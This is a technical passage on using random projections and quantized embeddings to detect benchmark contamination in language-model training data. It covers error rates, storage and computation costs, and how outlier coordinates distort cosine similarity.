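Shorter vectors also speed up the search, because the software has to read every stored vector unless it uses an additional index. At 5 gigabytes per second, reading the full vectors takes four and a half hours, while reading the 256-coordinate sketches takes 17 minutes.

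### The cost of embedding and comparing

Producing the vectors costs far more computation than comparing them. A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. With 200 tokens per chunk, an embedding model of 8 billion parameters and 10,000 benchmark items, the totals for the hypothetical corpus are:

| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Embedding all chunks | 3 × 10²² |
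| Multiplying all vectors by R, q = 256 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Comparing all full vectors with all benchmark items | 8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Comparing all sketches with all benchmark items | 5 × 10¹⁶ |

Sketches reduce the computation needed to compare vectors by a factor of sixteen, but this hardly changes the total, because comparing the full vectors would have taken only about one 40,000th of the computation used for embedding.

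Multiplying by R takes even less computation. Fandina and colleagues review a long line of research on faster projections, because a dense random matrix requires on the order of q × d operations per vector. That can be the largest part of the computation when the original vectors take little work to produce, as word counts do. For text embeddings, it takes about 2 million operations per chunk, compared with 3 trillion for running the embedding model, so even an instantaneous projection would save less than a millionth of the work.

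Spiesberger and colleagues reported processing 350 million chunks, or 260 gigabytes, in about two days on eight H100 graphics processors. At that speed, 10 billion chunks would take the same processors about 57 days. The 260-gigabyte figure is uncertain, because the dataset sizes in the paper's appendix add up to only about 67 gigabytes. But 260 is more plausible, because the researchers dropped chunks shorter than 50 tokens, and 350 million chunks of at least that length would barely fit into 67 gigabytes.

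A smaller embedding model would save far more computation than any sketch. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, the model in NVIDIA's pipeline, has about a thirteenth as many parameters as an 8-billion-parameter model and needs proportionally fewer operations. But a smaller model may be worse at recognizing duplicates.

### When the benchmarks are known in advance

A developer who already has the list of benchmarks can compare each training vector with the benchmark vectors as it is produced and then discard it, as NVIDIA does, so they don't need to store an index of the corpus. The vectors for 10,000 benchmark items take only 82 megabytes. The comparison adds negligible computation and avoids sketching errors.

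Most of the recent pipelines work in this direction, including the word-overlap scan in *K2-Horizon*. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA processed the training data in separate shards on ordinary processors, which requested embeddings and judgments from remote servers.

The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes an exception, a cybersecurity model whose developers indexed the embeddings of their post-training corpus and searched the index for each benchmark item. Such an index saves time when new benchmarks keep appearing, because checking each one means embedding only a few thousand questions rather than spending another 57 days embedding the corpus.

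The developers kept candidates with cosines between 0.75 and 0.95, reasoning that exact matching had already caught texts with higher values. But a copy with one changed word can have a cosine above 0.95 without being an exact match, and only a check for partial word overlap would then find it. An upper limit would also discard some duplicates because of sketching error. At q = 256, the sketch estimate for a duplicate with a true cosine of 0.94 has a standard deviation of 0.007, so it would sometimes exceed 0.95. A sketch search should therefore have only a lower limit.

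A stored index is useful only as long as the embedding model that produced it is available. Different models give the same text unrelated vectors, so an auditor has to embed every future benchmark with the model used for the corpus. Switching to a better model means embedding the whole corpus again. It helps to keep a copy of the model, because a provider may withdraw or update one that is available only online.

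### Searching in stages

Running a fast search before an exact comparison is already common for strings. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a pipeline for removing duplicate documents from pre-training data. After deleting exact copies, the software uses MinHash to find pairs that may be near-duplicates. MinHash is a sketch that reduces each text to a short list of hash values, and the share of values on which two lists agree estimates the texts' word overlap. For each candidate pair, the software then computes the edit distance, which is the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other.

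The developers designed the pipeline to run fast and find as many duplicates as possible, accepting some false positives. They sometimes skip the full edit-distance check for very long documents and highly repetitive groups. The equivalent in a contamination check would be to delete texts based on the sketched cosine alone, which would remove many hard negatives for no benefit.

With sketches of embeddings, the whole check could run as follows:

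1. The auditor splits the corpus into chunks, embeds them, multiplies each vector by R and divides each sketch by its own norm. The stored sketch comes with a pointer to the text.
2. When a new benchmark appears, the auditor embeds its items with the same model and sketches them with the same R. The search returns every chunk above the lowered threshold, which is 0.80 in the example with 256 coordinates.
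3. The auditor retrieves or recomputes the full vectors of these candidates and keeps those with a true cosine of at least 0.85.
4. A language model judges the remaining pairs.

The auditor can keep the full vectors for the third step in slow, inexpensive storage, but still has to pay for 82 terabytes. The alternative is to embed the candidates again. If each of 10,000 benchmark items has a million hard negatives at 0.7, a search with 256 coordinates returns about 1.3 million of them in total. At the speed of the Olmo 3 search, eight H100 processors could embed these again in about eleven minutes. With 64 coordinates and a threshold of 0.74, the search would return up to 2.7 billion, and embedding that many would take more than two weeks.

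Because the rows of R are independent, the first 64 coordinates of a 256-coordinate sketch are also a valid sketch once rescaled to norm 1. Software could compare these 64 coordinates first and read the other 192 only for chunks that pass. Lengthening a sketch later requires the full vectors, so it makes sense to err on the long side.

The third step keeps sketching errors from adding to the judge's workload. Judging is expensive, so developers already ration it. *What Should We Remove?* (2026), a study of contamination in data for reinforcement learning, uses an existing pipeline that compares every training item with every benchmark item by exact text, word overlap and cosine. A judge had labeled only some of the resulting candidates, and a fixed rule based on word overlap and cosine decides the others. If sketching errors lengthened the candidate list and the judge labeled the same number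 of items, such a rule would decide more cases.

### Measuring what the search misses

The calculated miss rates cover only the error that sketching adds. They don't include misses caused by duplicates whose full-vector similarity is below the threshold, chunks that cut a question in half, or software bugs. To measure the total miss rate, an auditor can plant altered benchmark items in the corpus, run the whole pipeline, and count how many it misses.

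Developers use similar tests to tune string-based checks. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project that builds training data for reasoning models, altered questions from MATH500, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench in three ways. One was to put the question into a longer text that begins with a phrase like "Please help me solve this problem". The project found that looser matching rules greatly increased false positives. A looser threshold does less harm in a staged search, because the full vectors and the judge can still reject the extra candidates.

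Planted items should go through the same splitting and embedding as the rest of the corpus. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, word overlap, cosine and the judge together found every question that NVIDIA had planted among other questions. NVIDIA's cosine score uses the best-matching pair of short windows. A pipeline that computes one vector for up to 2,048 tokens could do much worse on the same questions, and no choice of q would fix that.

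Counting the losses separately at each step is also useful. Suppose 1,000 of the planted duplicates score above the threshold with the full vectors, and the sketch search finds all of them. If misses are independent, the sketches lose fewer than 0.3 percent of such duplicates, with 95 percent confidence. A single R can make errors bunch together, so the auditor should repeat this step with several matrices. Each repeat takes little compute, because only the planted items and the benchmark items need new sketches.

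The largest loss will probably come from the full-vector comparison rather than from sketching. In NVIDIA's test, full vectors with a threshold of 0.85 missed 38.8 percent of the altered Terminal-Bench tasks. Sketches of 256 coordinates, with the threshold lowered to 0.80, would lose at most about 1 percent of the tasks that the full vectors had found.

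## Sparse, one-bit and learned ways to shorten vectors

The calculations so far assume a Gaussian sketch with 16 bits per coordinate. An auditor can also use a simpler random matrix, store fewer bits per coordinate, or fit the method to a sample of vectors. Simpler matrices work about as well as Gaussian ones unless they are mostly zeros. For the same storage, many coordinates with few bits each usually give more accurate cosines than a few precise coordinates. Fitted methods can work well on texts like those in the sample, but a new benchmark may not resemble them.

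### Random signs and matrices with many zeros

In a 2003 paper, Dimitris Achlioptas replaced the normal draws in R with two simpler kinds of entry. In one version, every entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the other, two thirds of the entries are 0 and the rest are +√3 or −√3. Later versions have more zeros, with a fraction 1/s of the entries set to +√s or −√s and the rest to 0. At s = 100, the projection takes a hundredth as many multiplications as a dense one.

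All these entries have mean 0 and variance 1 before division by √q. They differ in their fourth moment, the average of the entry's fourth power, which is also written s. It is 1 for random signs, and 3 for normal draws and for Achlioptas's second version. *OPORP* gives the variance of the sketched dot product for any s:

Var(Rx·Ry) = (‖x‖²‖y‖² + (x·y)² + (s − 3)Σxᵢ²yᵢ²)/q.

The last term is new, but it is zero when s = 3 and tiny when both vectors spread their norms over many coordinates. For two unit vectors with 4,096 coordinates of equal magnitude, Σxᵢ²yᵢ² is 1/4,096.

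The term matters when a single coordinate dominates, as can happen in vectors from trained models. Suppose x and y are unit vectors, and one coordinate, with the same sign in both, holds 90 percent of each vector's squared norm. The rest of each vector is spread thinly over thousands of coordinates, and the two remainders are perpendicular. The cosine is then 0.9, and Σxᵢ²yᵢ² is about 0.81.

With random signs, the large coordinate contributes exactly 0.9/q to the dot product in every row, because (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1, so all the error comes from the small coordinates. With s = 100 and q = 256, only 2.6 rows on average have a nonzero entry for the large coordinate, and its contribution in each of those rows is multiplied by 100.

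### What happens to the cosine

For the sketched cosine, *OPORP* proves that, when q is large,

Var(sketched cosine) ≈ ((1 − ρ²)² + (s − 3)A)/q,

where, for x and y scaled to norm 1,

A = Σ(xᵢyᵢ − ρ(xᵢ² + yᵢ²)/2)².

For identical vectors, xᵢ = yᵢ and ρ = 1, so every term of A is zero. For other pairs, A is at most (1 − ρ²)²/2, because a larger value would make the variance for random signs negative. The extra error therefore shrinks as the vectors become parallel, as the original error does. At ρ = 0.95 and q = 256, a matrix with s = 10 gives a standard deviation of at most 0.013, compared with 0.006 for the Gaussian sketch.

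In the example with the dominant coordinate, A is about 0.0081:

| Entries of R | s | Standard deviation of the dot product (q = 256) | Standard deviation of the cosine (q = 256) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 1 | 0.027 | 0.009 |
| Normal, or two thirds zeros | 3 | 0.084 | 0.012 |
| 90% zeros | 10 | 0.171 | 0.019 |
| 99% zeros | 100 | 0.560 | formula unreliable |

The cosine formula fails in the last row because q is not much larger than s. In 7.6 percent of such matrices, the column for the large coordinate contains only zeros, and the sketched cosine drops from 0.9 to about 0. Near-duplicates are also affected. If the remainders of the two vectors had a cosine of 0.5, the true cosine would be 0.95, but a matrix with that column of zeros would give about 0.5. If the whole corpus shared one such matrix, the error would affect every pair whose similarity depends on that coordinate.

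*OPORP* tests sparse matrices on word counts from 65,536 documents. For the vectors of "Hong" and "Kong", which have a cosine of 0.96, the sketched cosine had more than four times the variance of a sign-based sketch once s exceeded 40. For "San" and "Francisco", which have a cosine of 0.56, it had less than twice the variance even at s = 200. The paper concludes that s around 10 generally works well.

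Its own method goes further and uses each coordinate only once. The software shuffles the coordinates, multiplies each by a random sign, cuts the list into q equal bins and adds up each bin. The variance of the cosine is then

((1 − ρ²)² − 2A)/q × (d − q)/(d − 1).

The last factor cuts the variance by 25 percent when 1,024 coordinates are reduced to 256, and by 6 percent when 4,096 are reduced to 256. Multipliers drawn from a normal distribution don't work here because each coordinate gets only one, so the error from a multiplier that is too large or too small never averages out, however many bins there are.

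The speed of these methods hardly matters for text embeddings, since embedding the text takes nearly all the computation. Random signs are still a good default because they are easier to generate than normal draws and, by either formula, at least as accurate.

### Keeping only the signs

In 2002, Moses Charikar described a sketch, now known as SimHash, that keeps only one bit for each coordinate of Rx, 1 if positive and 0 if negative. Software compares two texts by counting the bits that differ. The norm of x doesn't affect the sketch, because multiplying x by a positive number changes no signs.

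With a Gaussian R, the probability that a given bit differs between x and y is θ/π, where θ is the angle between them. Each row of R defines a boundary through the origin, and the bit records which side the vector is on. In the plane containing x and y, this boundary is a line in a random direction. The possible directions span π radians, and the line separates the two vectors only if it falls within the angle θ between them.

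At ρ = 0.95, the angle is 18.2 degrees, so about 10.1 percent of the bits differ. Multiplying the observed share by π gives an estimate of the angle, and its cosine estimates ρ. With m bits, the variance is approximately

(1 − ρ²) θ(π − θ)/m.

A sketch of 256 16-bit numbers takes up 4,096 bits, enough for SimHash to store 4,096 signs. For a pair with cosine ρ = 0.95, about 414 of the signs will differ, give or take 19. The cosine estimated from the signs has a standard deviation of 0.0046, compared with 0.0061 for the 256 numbers. Above a cosine of about 0.983, the 256 numbers give the more precise estimate.

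This comparison is too favorable to SimHash, because a sketch coordinate doesn't need 16 bits. Rounding to 8 bits adds almost no error and lets 512 coordinates fit in the same space, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.0043.

### Rounding a rotated vector

RaBitQ and TurboQuant are vector quantizers. They keep every coordinate of a vector but store each one with a few bits. Both first apply a random rotation, which preserves norms and angles and spreads a dominant coordinate over all the others.

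*Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (Martinico, Nardini and colleagues, 2026) describes the one-bit version of RaBitQ. The software subtracts the collection's average vector, rotates the result and stores the sign of every coordinate, together with 8 bytes of metadata. Versions with more bits also record how large each coordinate is.

Unlike SimHash, RaBitQ can compare these signs with a benchmark vector y at full or nearly full precision. Leaving out the subtraction of the average, let x have norm 1 and let x̂ be the vector of its signs after rotation. The estimate of the dot product is

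x̂·y / x̂·x,

where y and x are also rotated, and the software computes x̂·x when it stores the text. If y equals x, the estimate is exactly 1. The division corrects for rounding much as the sketched cosine corrects for stretching. For other vectors of norm 1, the standard deviation works out to about 0.76√(1 − ρ²)/√d.

With 4,096 bits per text, not counting the metadata, the methods compare as follows:

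| What is stored | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 sketch coordinates, 16 bits each | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.0061 | 0.0012 |
| 512 sketch coordinates, 8 bits each | 0.044 | 0.023 | 0.0043 | 0.0009 |
| 4,096 signs, SimHash | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.0046 | 0.0014 |
| 4,096 signs, RaBitQ | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.0037 | 0.0017 |

The largest differences are in the first two columns, which cover most of a corpus. At ρ = 0.7, one-bit RaBitQ has about a quarter of the error of the original sketch, so a search would let through far fewer hard negatives. The larger error at 0.99 hardly matters, because such a pair is far above any useful threshold.

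*TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) rounds coordinates to levels calculated once, without any data. This is possible because, after rotation, each coordinate of a vector of norm 1 is roughly normal with variance 1/d, whatever the text was. The levels minimize the rounding error for that distribution but bias the dot products. A second version removes the bias by reserving one bit per coordinate for a sign sketch of the rounding error. For vectors of norm 1, the variance of its dot products is at most about 1.57/d with one bit per coordinate and 0.047/d with four.

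A bound on the variance only weakly limits the probability of large, rare errors. With d = 4,096, one bit per coordinate and a threshold of 0.85, an unrelated text with a true similarity of 0.5 crosses the threshold if its score is 0.35 too high. From the variance alone, the probability of an error that large can be as high as 0.3 percent, or 30 billion false alarms in 10¹³ comparisons. The true number is probably far smaller, but the theorem doesn't prove it. RaBitQ has a direct bound on large errors, and Gao, Gou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting RaBitQ and TurboQuant* that this bound's dependence on the failure probability is the best possible.

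They also tested both methods on 100,000 text embeddings with 1,536 coordinates. With two or more bits per coordinate, RaBitQ's dot products had a smaller standard deviation and maximum error than those of TurboQuant's unbiased version. RaBitQ also found the nearest neighbor more often on all three datasets in their search test. Some of these researchers developed RaBitQ, so they have an interest in the result, but they published their code and averaged the search results over ten random rotations. They could not reproduce several results in *TurboQuant*, which reported the opposite ranking. *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work* (2026) likewise finds that EDEN, an older quantizer, is more accurate with two bits than TurboQuant's unbiased version with three.

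### Learned codebooks against random rotation

The search index in *K2-Horizon*, with its learned lists of vector pieces, is an example of product quantization. Martinico and colleagues compared it with RaBitQ at nearly equal storage, with RaBitQ using 8 more bytes per vector. They measured the share of the true ten nearest neighbors that each method placed in its own top ten:

| Vectors | Coordinates | RaBitQ, 1 bit | Product quantization, same size | RaBitQ, 4 bits | Product quantization, same size |
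|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT1M, image features | 128 | 25.7% | 55.2% | 84.5% | 87.8% |
| Dragon, text embeddings | 768 | 66.6% | 68.5% | 93.9% | 94.2% |
| Snowflake, text embeddings | 1,024 | 82.1% | 79.8% | 96.6% | 95.4% |

Learning the lists helped greatly with the strongly clustered image features, but not with the longest text embeddings. It was also slower. At the smallest size, product quantization took 132 seconds to process the Snowflake vectors, while RaBitQ took 1.8 seconds.

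The test counts a neighbor as lost if it falls from tenth to eleventh place, a strict standard that may make even 82 percent look poor for a contamination check. The researchers also built a search index that works like the staged contamination check, picking candidates with one-bit codes and rescoring them with 16-bit vectors. It reached 99 percent.

### Fitting the short vectors to the data

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a sample of vectors varies most, then describes every vector by its coordinates along the first q of them. No other linear method with q coordinates reconstructs the sample with a smaller average squared error. If the embeddings vary mainly along a few hundred directions, PCA can shorten them to a few hundred coordinates with very little error.

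Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *RAE*, compared PCA with a small neural network of their own, a regularized autoencoder. One matrix shortens the vector, and a second tries to reconstruct the original. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on large matrix entries, which is meant to make the first matrix stretch all directions by similar factors. The table shows the share of each text's five nearest neighbors that remained after shortening, for film reviews whose embeddings had 768 coordinates:

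| Nearest neighbors by | PCA, 256 coordinates | PCA, 512 coordinates | RAE, 256 coordinates | RAE, 512 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 93.4% | 99.1% | 91.9% | 94.6% |
| Cosine | 70.9% | 71.2% | 87.8% | 87.6% |

Doubling the number of coordinates barely improves PCA's cosine result, although the distances become almost perfect. This is probably because standard PCA first subtracts the average vector, which changes angles but not distances. An auditor could skip the subtraction, so the table probably exaggerates RAE's advantage. The study also doesn't include random projection as a baseline.

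Zhang and Zhao offer a proof that limits how unevenly RAE can stretch different vectors. The proof assumes that the smallest stretching factor is above zero, but RAE's matrix, like every sketch matrix, sends some nonzero vectors to zero. The limit therefore holds only for differences along the directions that the matrix keeps. A random matrix discards random directions, whereas a trained matrix discards those along which its training sample varied little. Texts on a new subject may differ along those discarded directions.

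Developers train Matryoshka embedding models so that the first coordinates of a vector, say the first 256, also work as an embedding. Shortening a vector then only requires dropping the other coordinates and scaling the result to norm 1. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs Meet Isolation Kernel* that OpenAI and Google offer such embeddings, but that this requires training the whole model. They also cite experiments in which retrieval became markedly worse after shortening. The shortened vectors are not meant to reproduce the cosines of the full ones, so a threshold chosen for the full vectors may not fit them.

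The same researchers propose a method that needs a sample of the corpus but no training. It builds thousands of random decision trees, each of which divides the space of embeddings into a few regions. The similarity of two texts is the share of trees that put both in the same region. On HotpotQA, with embeddings of 4,096 coordinates, the resulting codes took up an eighth of the storage, and a standard retrieval score fell from 74.1 to 73.2. The researchers chose the number of regions separately for each dataset.

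### Benchmarks unlike the sample

Future benchmarks can't be part of the sample to which an auditor fits a method. The methods differ in how much this matters:

| Method | What it preserves | What it needs in advance | Possible failure on unfamiliar texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian or sign sketch, SimHash | Cosine of any fixed pair, with a known error | Nothing about the data | None due to the subject |
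| RaBitQ | Dot products of any fixed pair | Average vector of the collection | Larger errors for texts far from the average |
| TurboQuant | Dot products of any fixed pair | Nothing about the data | None due to the subject |
| Product quantization | Position relative to learned entries | Sample of vectors | Large rounding errors far from every entry |
| PCA, RAE | Directions needed to reconstruct the sample | Sample of vectors | Loss of directions that distinguish the new texts |
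| Matryoshka | Similarities rewarded in training | A model trained for cutting | Loss of distinctions held in later coordinates |
| Random trees | Shared regions of the space | Sample and a suitable number of regions | Unrelated texts together in large, sparsely filled regions |

Suppose PCA was fitted to ordinary web pages, and a new benchmark consists of formal proofs whose vectors have half their squared norm in the discarded directions. If a training text's vector has the same length as a benchmark item's, matches it in the kept directions and is perpendicular to it in the discarded ones, the cosine between the full vectors is 0.5. After shortening, it is 1. Rechecking flagged pairs with the full vectors would catch this false alarm, but it wouldn't recover a match that the shortened vectors missed.

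A duplicate might have a cosine of 0.7 with the item in the kept half of the vector and 1 in the discarded half. The full vectors have a cosine of 0.85, but the shortened ones have a cosine of 0.7, so a search with a threshold of 0.80 would miss the duplicate.

Zhang and Zhao fitted RAE to 90% of each dataset and tested it on the other 10%, so their results don't cover this situation. Planting altered copies of a new benchmark's items would reveal such losses, but fitting a new PCA to correct them requires the corpus's full vectors.

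## Where vectors from trained models break the argument

The guarantee for a Gaussian sketch holds for any vectors, including those from a trained model, as long as the vectors and the texts they represent were chosen independently of the projection matrix R. Most failures with learned vectors occur because the cosine of two embeddings is a poor guide to whether the texts are duplicates. The sketch still closely approximates that cosine, so the full vectors would give the same wrong answer.

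An auditor can separate the two kinds of failure by computing full and sketched cosines for the same few thousand pairs. If the differences have a standard deviation of about (1 − ρ²)/√q, the sketch is working. Any low scores for duplicates or high scores for unrelated texts then come from the cosine or the embedding model.

Such faults are common even in good models. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 embedding models on seven datasets. One dataset, PAWS, contains sentence pairs with scrambled words, which can look alike but differ in meaning. Among the ten models with the most evenly spread vectors, the rank correlation between the cosine and the correct label averaged only 0.24 on PAWS, compared with 0.59 on ordinary question pairs from Quora. Longer sketches would not improve either correlation.

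### A component that all vectors share

Vectors from one model often point in roughly the same direction, whatever the text. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) reports that in almost all models, the cosines between the input vectors of single tokens are mostly positive. Parupudi's measurements show how much sentence vectors differ in this respect:

| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Share of variance in the largest coordinate |
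|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.954 | 8.4% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.406 | 2.6% |
| BGE-large | 0.308 | 0.2% |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.4% |

Suppose the common component accounts for 90 percent of every vector's squared norm, and the remaining 10 percent is specific to the text. The cosine between two texts' vectors is then 0.9 plus a tenth of the cosine between their specific parts. Unrelated texts, whose specific parts are perpendicular, have a cosine of 0.90. Duplicates whose specific parts have a cosine of 0.9 reach 0.99.

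If the original vectors have norm 1, sketches of 256 coordinates give these results:

| | Unrelated pair | Duplicate pair |
|---|---|---|
| True cosine | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Standard deviation of the sketched cosine | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Standard deviation of the sketched dot product | 0.084 | 0.088 |
| Error rate of the sketched cosine at a threshold of 0.945 | about 1 in 2 million | practically zero |
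| Error rate of the sketched dot product at the same threshold | 29% | 31% |

The sketched cosine separates the pairs easily, while the dot product hardly does, because its error is as large as the gap of 0.09.

Most of that error comes from the random matrix stretching the common component. The stretching affects all the scores for one benchmark item in much the same way, so the dot product works better for ranking texts than for applying a threshold. An unrelated text has only a 0.06 percent chance of outranking the duplicate, by Tadić and colleagues' formula for flips. Among a million unrelated texts, however, about 580 would outrank it, enough to push the duplicate off a list of 100. The sketched cosine would practically never reverse the order.

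A high baseline cosine is harmless as long as the auditor sets the threshold accordingly. E5-large gives random pairs an average cosine of about 0.7, yet Parupudi found no measure noticeably better than cosine for the group of models that includes it.

Cosine similarity can rank texts wrongly when they contain different amounts of the common component. Suppose this component holds 99 percent of the squared norm of a page of boilerplate, but 90 percent for a benchmark item and its semantic duplicate. The boilerplate is unrelated to the item, yet their cosine is √(0.9 × 0.99), or 0.944. If the specific parts of the duplicate and the item have a cosine of 0.4, the full cosine between them is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94. The boilerplate therefore ranks first even without projection. The error comes from the model's vectors and from a measure that counts the common component as similarity.

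### Centering the sketches

The usual remedy is to subtract the average vector, μ, from every vector before computing cosines. In the example, the boilerplate's cosine with the benchmark item is then 0, and the semantic duplicate's is 0.4.

An auditor who has already discarded the full vectors can still do this, because R is linear:

R(x − μ) = Rx − Rμ.

The average of the sketches equals the sketch of the average, Rμ, so the auditor can compute Rμ without the full vectors. The auditor subtracts Rμ from every sketch, including those of the benchmark items, and then divides each result by its norm. Scaling sketches to norm 1 first discards the lengths required for the subtraction, so an auditor who may want to center them later should also store each sketch's original norm.

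Instead of subtracting Rμ, the auditor can remove each sketch's component along Rμ. This deletes the common direction whatever the sketch's norm, so it works even on normalized sketches. With a Gaussian R, the remainder behaves like an ordinary sketch with one fewer coordinate, so the loss of accuracy at q = 256 is negligible.

The average cosine of random pairs shows whether centering is worth trying. For vectors of norm 1, it equals ‖μ‖², where μ is the mean vector. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) tested corrections for the mean on 38 embedding models and found that the benefit increased with ‖μ‖. The paper deliberately included many models with ‖μ‖ of at least 0.5, or an average cosine of at least 0.25, so the average benefit in other sets of models is probably smaller.

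More aggressive corrections can do harm. In one of the same paper's tests, full whitening, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, made every model worse. When Parupudi removed the ten directions of greatest variance from the ten evenly spread models, the average correlation with human labels fell by 0.014, because those directions contained useful information. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that search and similarity ratings generally benefit from evenly spread vectors, while classification and clustering may not.

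### Outlier coordinates

The common component sometimes lies almost entirely in one coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, called such coordinates "rogue dimensions". They split the cosine into each coordinate's contribution, xᵢyᵢ/(‖x‖‖y‖), and averaged each contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two late layers of the language model XLNet, one of 768 coordinates accounted for at least 99 percent of the average cosine. In the final layer, the top coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged close to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

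An outlier coordinate whose value is nearly the same for every text raises all the cosines, and centering removes this effect. If its value varies a lot, the coordinate also determines which pairs look similar. Suppose one coordinate holds 90 percent of each vector's squared norm and is positive for texts that end in a period and negative for the others. Two unrelated texts that both end in a period have a cosine of about 0.9. A benchmark item and a near-copy without the period might have a cosine of −0.9 + 0.09 = −0.81, where the 0.09 comes from all the other coordinates. If the two signs are equally common, the outlier coordinate's average is zero, so centering leaves it unchanged.

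The example is extreme, but Timkey and van Schijndel did find that rogue dimensions responded strongly to periods and to a token's position in the text. Removing one coordinate from the final layer of XLNet changed the cosines so much that the new ones explained less than 3 percent of the variance in the old ones. Subtracting the average helped most models but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Standardizing, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, brought the cosines closer to human similarity ratings in nearly all layers.

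*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a related phenomenon that affects only a few tokens. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four values were this extreme. They were always in the same two coordinates, belonged to the first token and the first period or line break, and barely changed from text to text. Setting them to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five tests from 69 to 37 percent, while replacing them with their averages made almost no difference. The model therefore uses them as constants, and they contain little information about the text.

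Later work has found such values in many newer models:

- *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but no more than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo. In the layers with large values, one or two directions accounted for 50 to 90 percent of the variance.
- *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that every language model it examined had a handful of coordinates 10 to 100 times as large as the median.
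- Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations to a single input coordinate of one layer. When its value passes a certain level, the layer's output contains the extreme values.
- *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the vector of an affected token keeps nearly the same direction whatever the input.

One affected token can dominate the average over a whole text. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's vector has a norm of about 3,000. If the other tokens' vectors have norms of about 20 and are unrelated to each other, then in an average over 200 tokens the first token contributes a vector of norm 15, and the others combined contribute a vector of norm 1.4. Any two texts of that length would have a cosine of about 0.99. With 2,000 tokens the cosine would be about 0.92, so it would reflect the length of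 the texts more than their content.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes this failure. When the researchers averaged over all tokens, almost any pair of words had a cosine of about 1.000, so they had to leave out the first token. Last-layer embeddings are probably less vulnerable, since Sun and colleagues found that the extreme values shrink in the last few layers.

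The clearest recent measurements come from a study of negation. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, averaged the difference in activations between negated and plain sentences, which gave one vector for each of four languages. They then compared the languages by cosine, before and after setting the largest coordinate to zero:

| Model | Share of squared norm in the largest coordinate | Average cosine between languages | Same, with that coordinate at zero |
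|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.2–52.7% | 0.540 | 0.642 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 85.5–92.6% | 0.960 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.9–93.2% | 0.965 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.1–3.8% | 0.679 | 0.677 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1–1.9% | 0.658 | 0.657 |

The two larger Gemma models are close to the invented example, in which one component has 90 percent of the squared norm. In the smallest model, the coordinate was large for some languages and tiny for others, so it lowered the average cosine. The researchers also added these vectors to the models' activations to insert or remove negation in translations. Zeroing the coordinate changed the success rate by less than one percentage point on average, so the coordinate that dominated the cosine contributed almost nothing to the vectors' effect on negation.

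These vectors are differences between activations, not embeddings of whole texts. In Parupudi's comparison, most models trained specifically to produce embeddings had no dominant coordinate. E5-Mistral-7B was an exception, with 2.6 percent of its variance in a single coordinate, above the 1 percent threshold at which Parupudi classifies a model's vectors as crowded into a few directions.

On the nine models above that limit, a measure that compares only the rank order of the coordinates correlated with the labels better than cosine did, by an average of 0.053 over the seven datasets. Removing the ten directions of greatest variance raised cosine's correlation from 0.324 to 0.417, while removing ten random directions barely changed the rank measure's advantage. A Gaussian sketch mixes the coordinates and loses their order, so the auditor could use the rank measure only when rechecking candidates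 with the full vectors.

The problem here comes from the model and from a measure that squares large values. An auditor can detect it by computing the largest coordinate's share of the squared norm and its share of the variance on a sample of full vectors. An outlier coordinate with the same value in every vector raises only the first share. Recomputing the cosines without that coordinate then shows how much it affects them.

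### Why rescaling has to come first

Outlier coordinates make projections that are mostly zeros less accurate, but they don't have this effect on a Gaussian sketch. The Gaussian sketch still preserves the cosine that the outliers have distorted, and standardizing after sketching can't correct it.

This is because each sketch coordinate is a sum over all the original coordinates. With the row (0.5, −1.2) from the earlier example, x = (3, 4) becomes 1.5 − 4.8 = −3.3. Shrinking the second coordinate tenfold before the projection gives 1.5 − 0.48 = 1.02. The vector (−6.6, 0) also becomes −3.3, but the same shrinking leaves it at −3.3. Someone who has only −3.3 can't tell which result is right. More rows narrow down the possibilities, but as long as q is smaller than d, infinitely many vectors share each sketch.

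Standardizing all the coordinates therefore requires the full vectors. It takes little computation if the software does it between the embedding and the projection, using averages and standard deviations from a sample. The auditor has to keep those numbers and apply them to every future benchmark.

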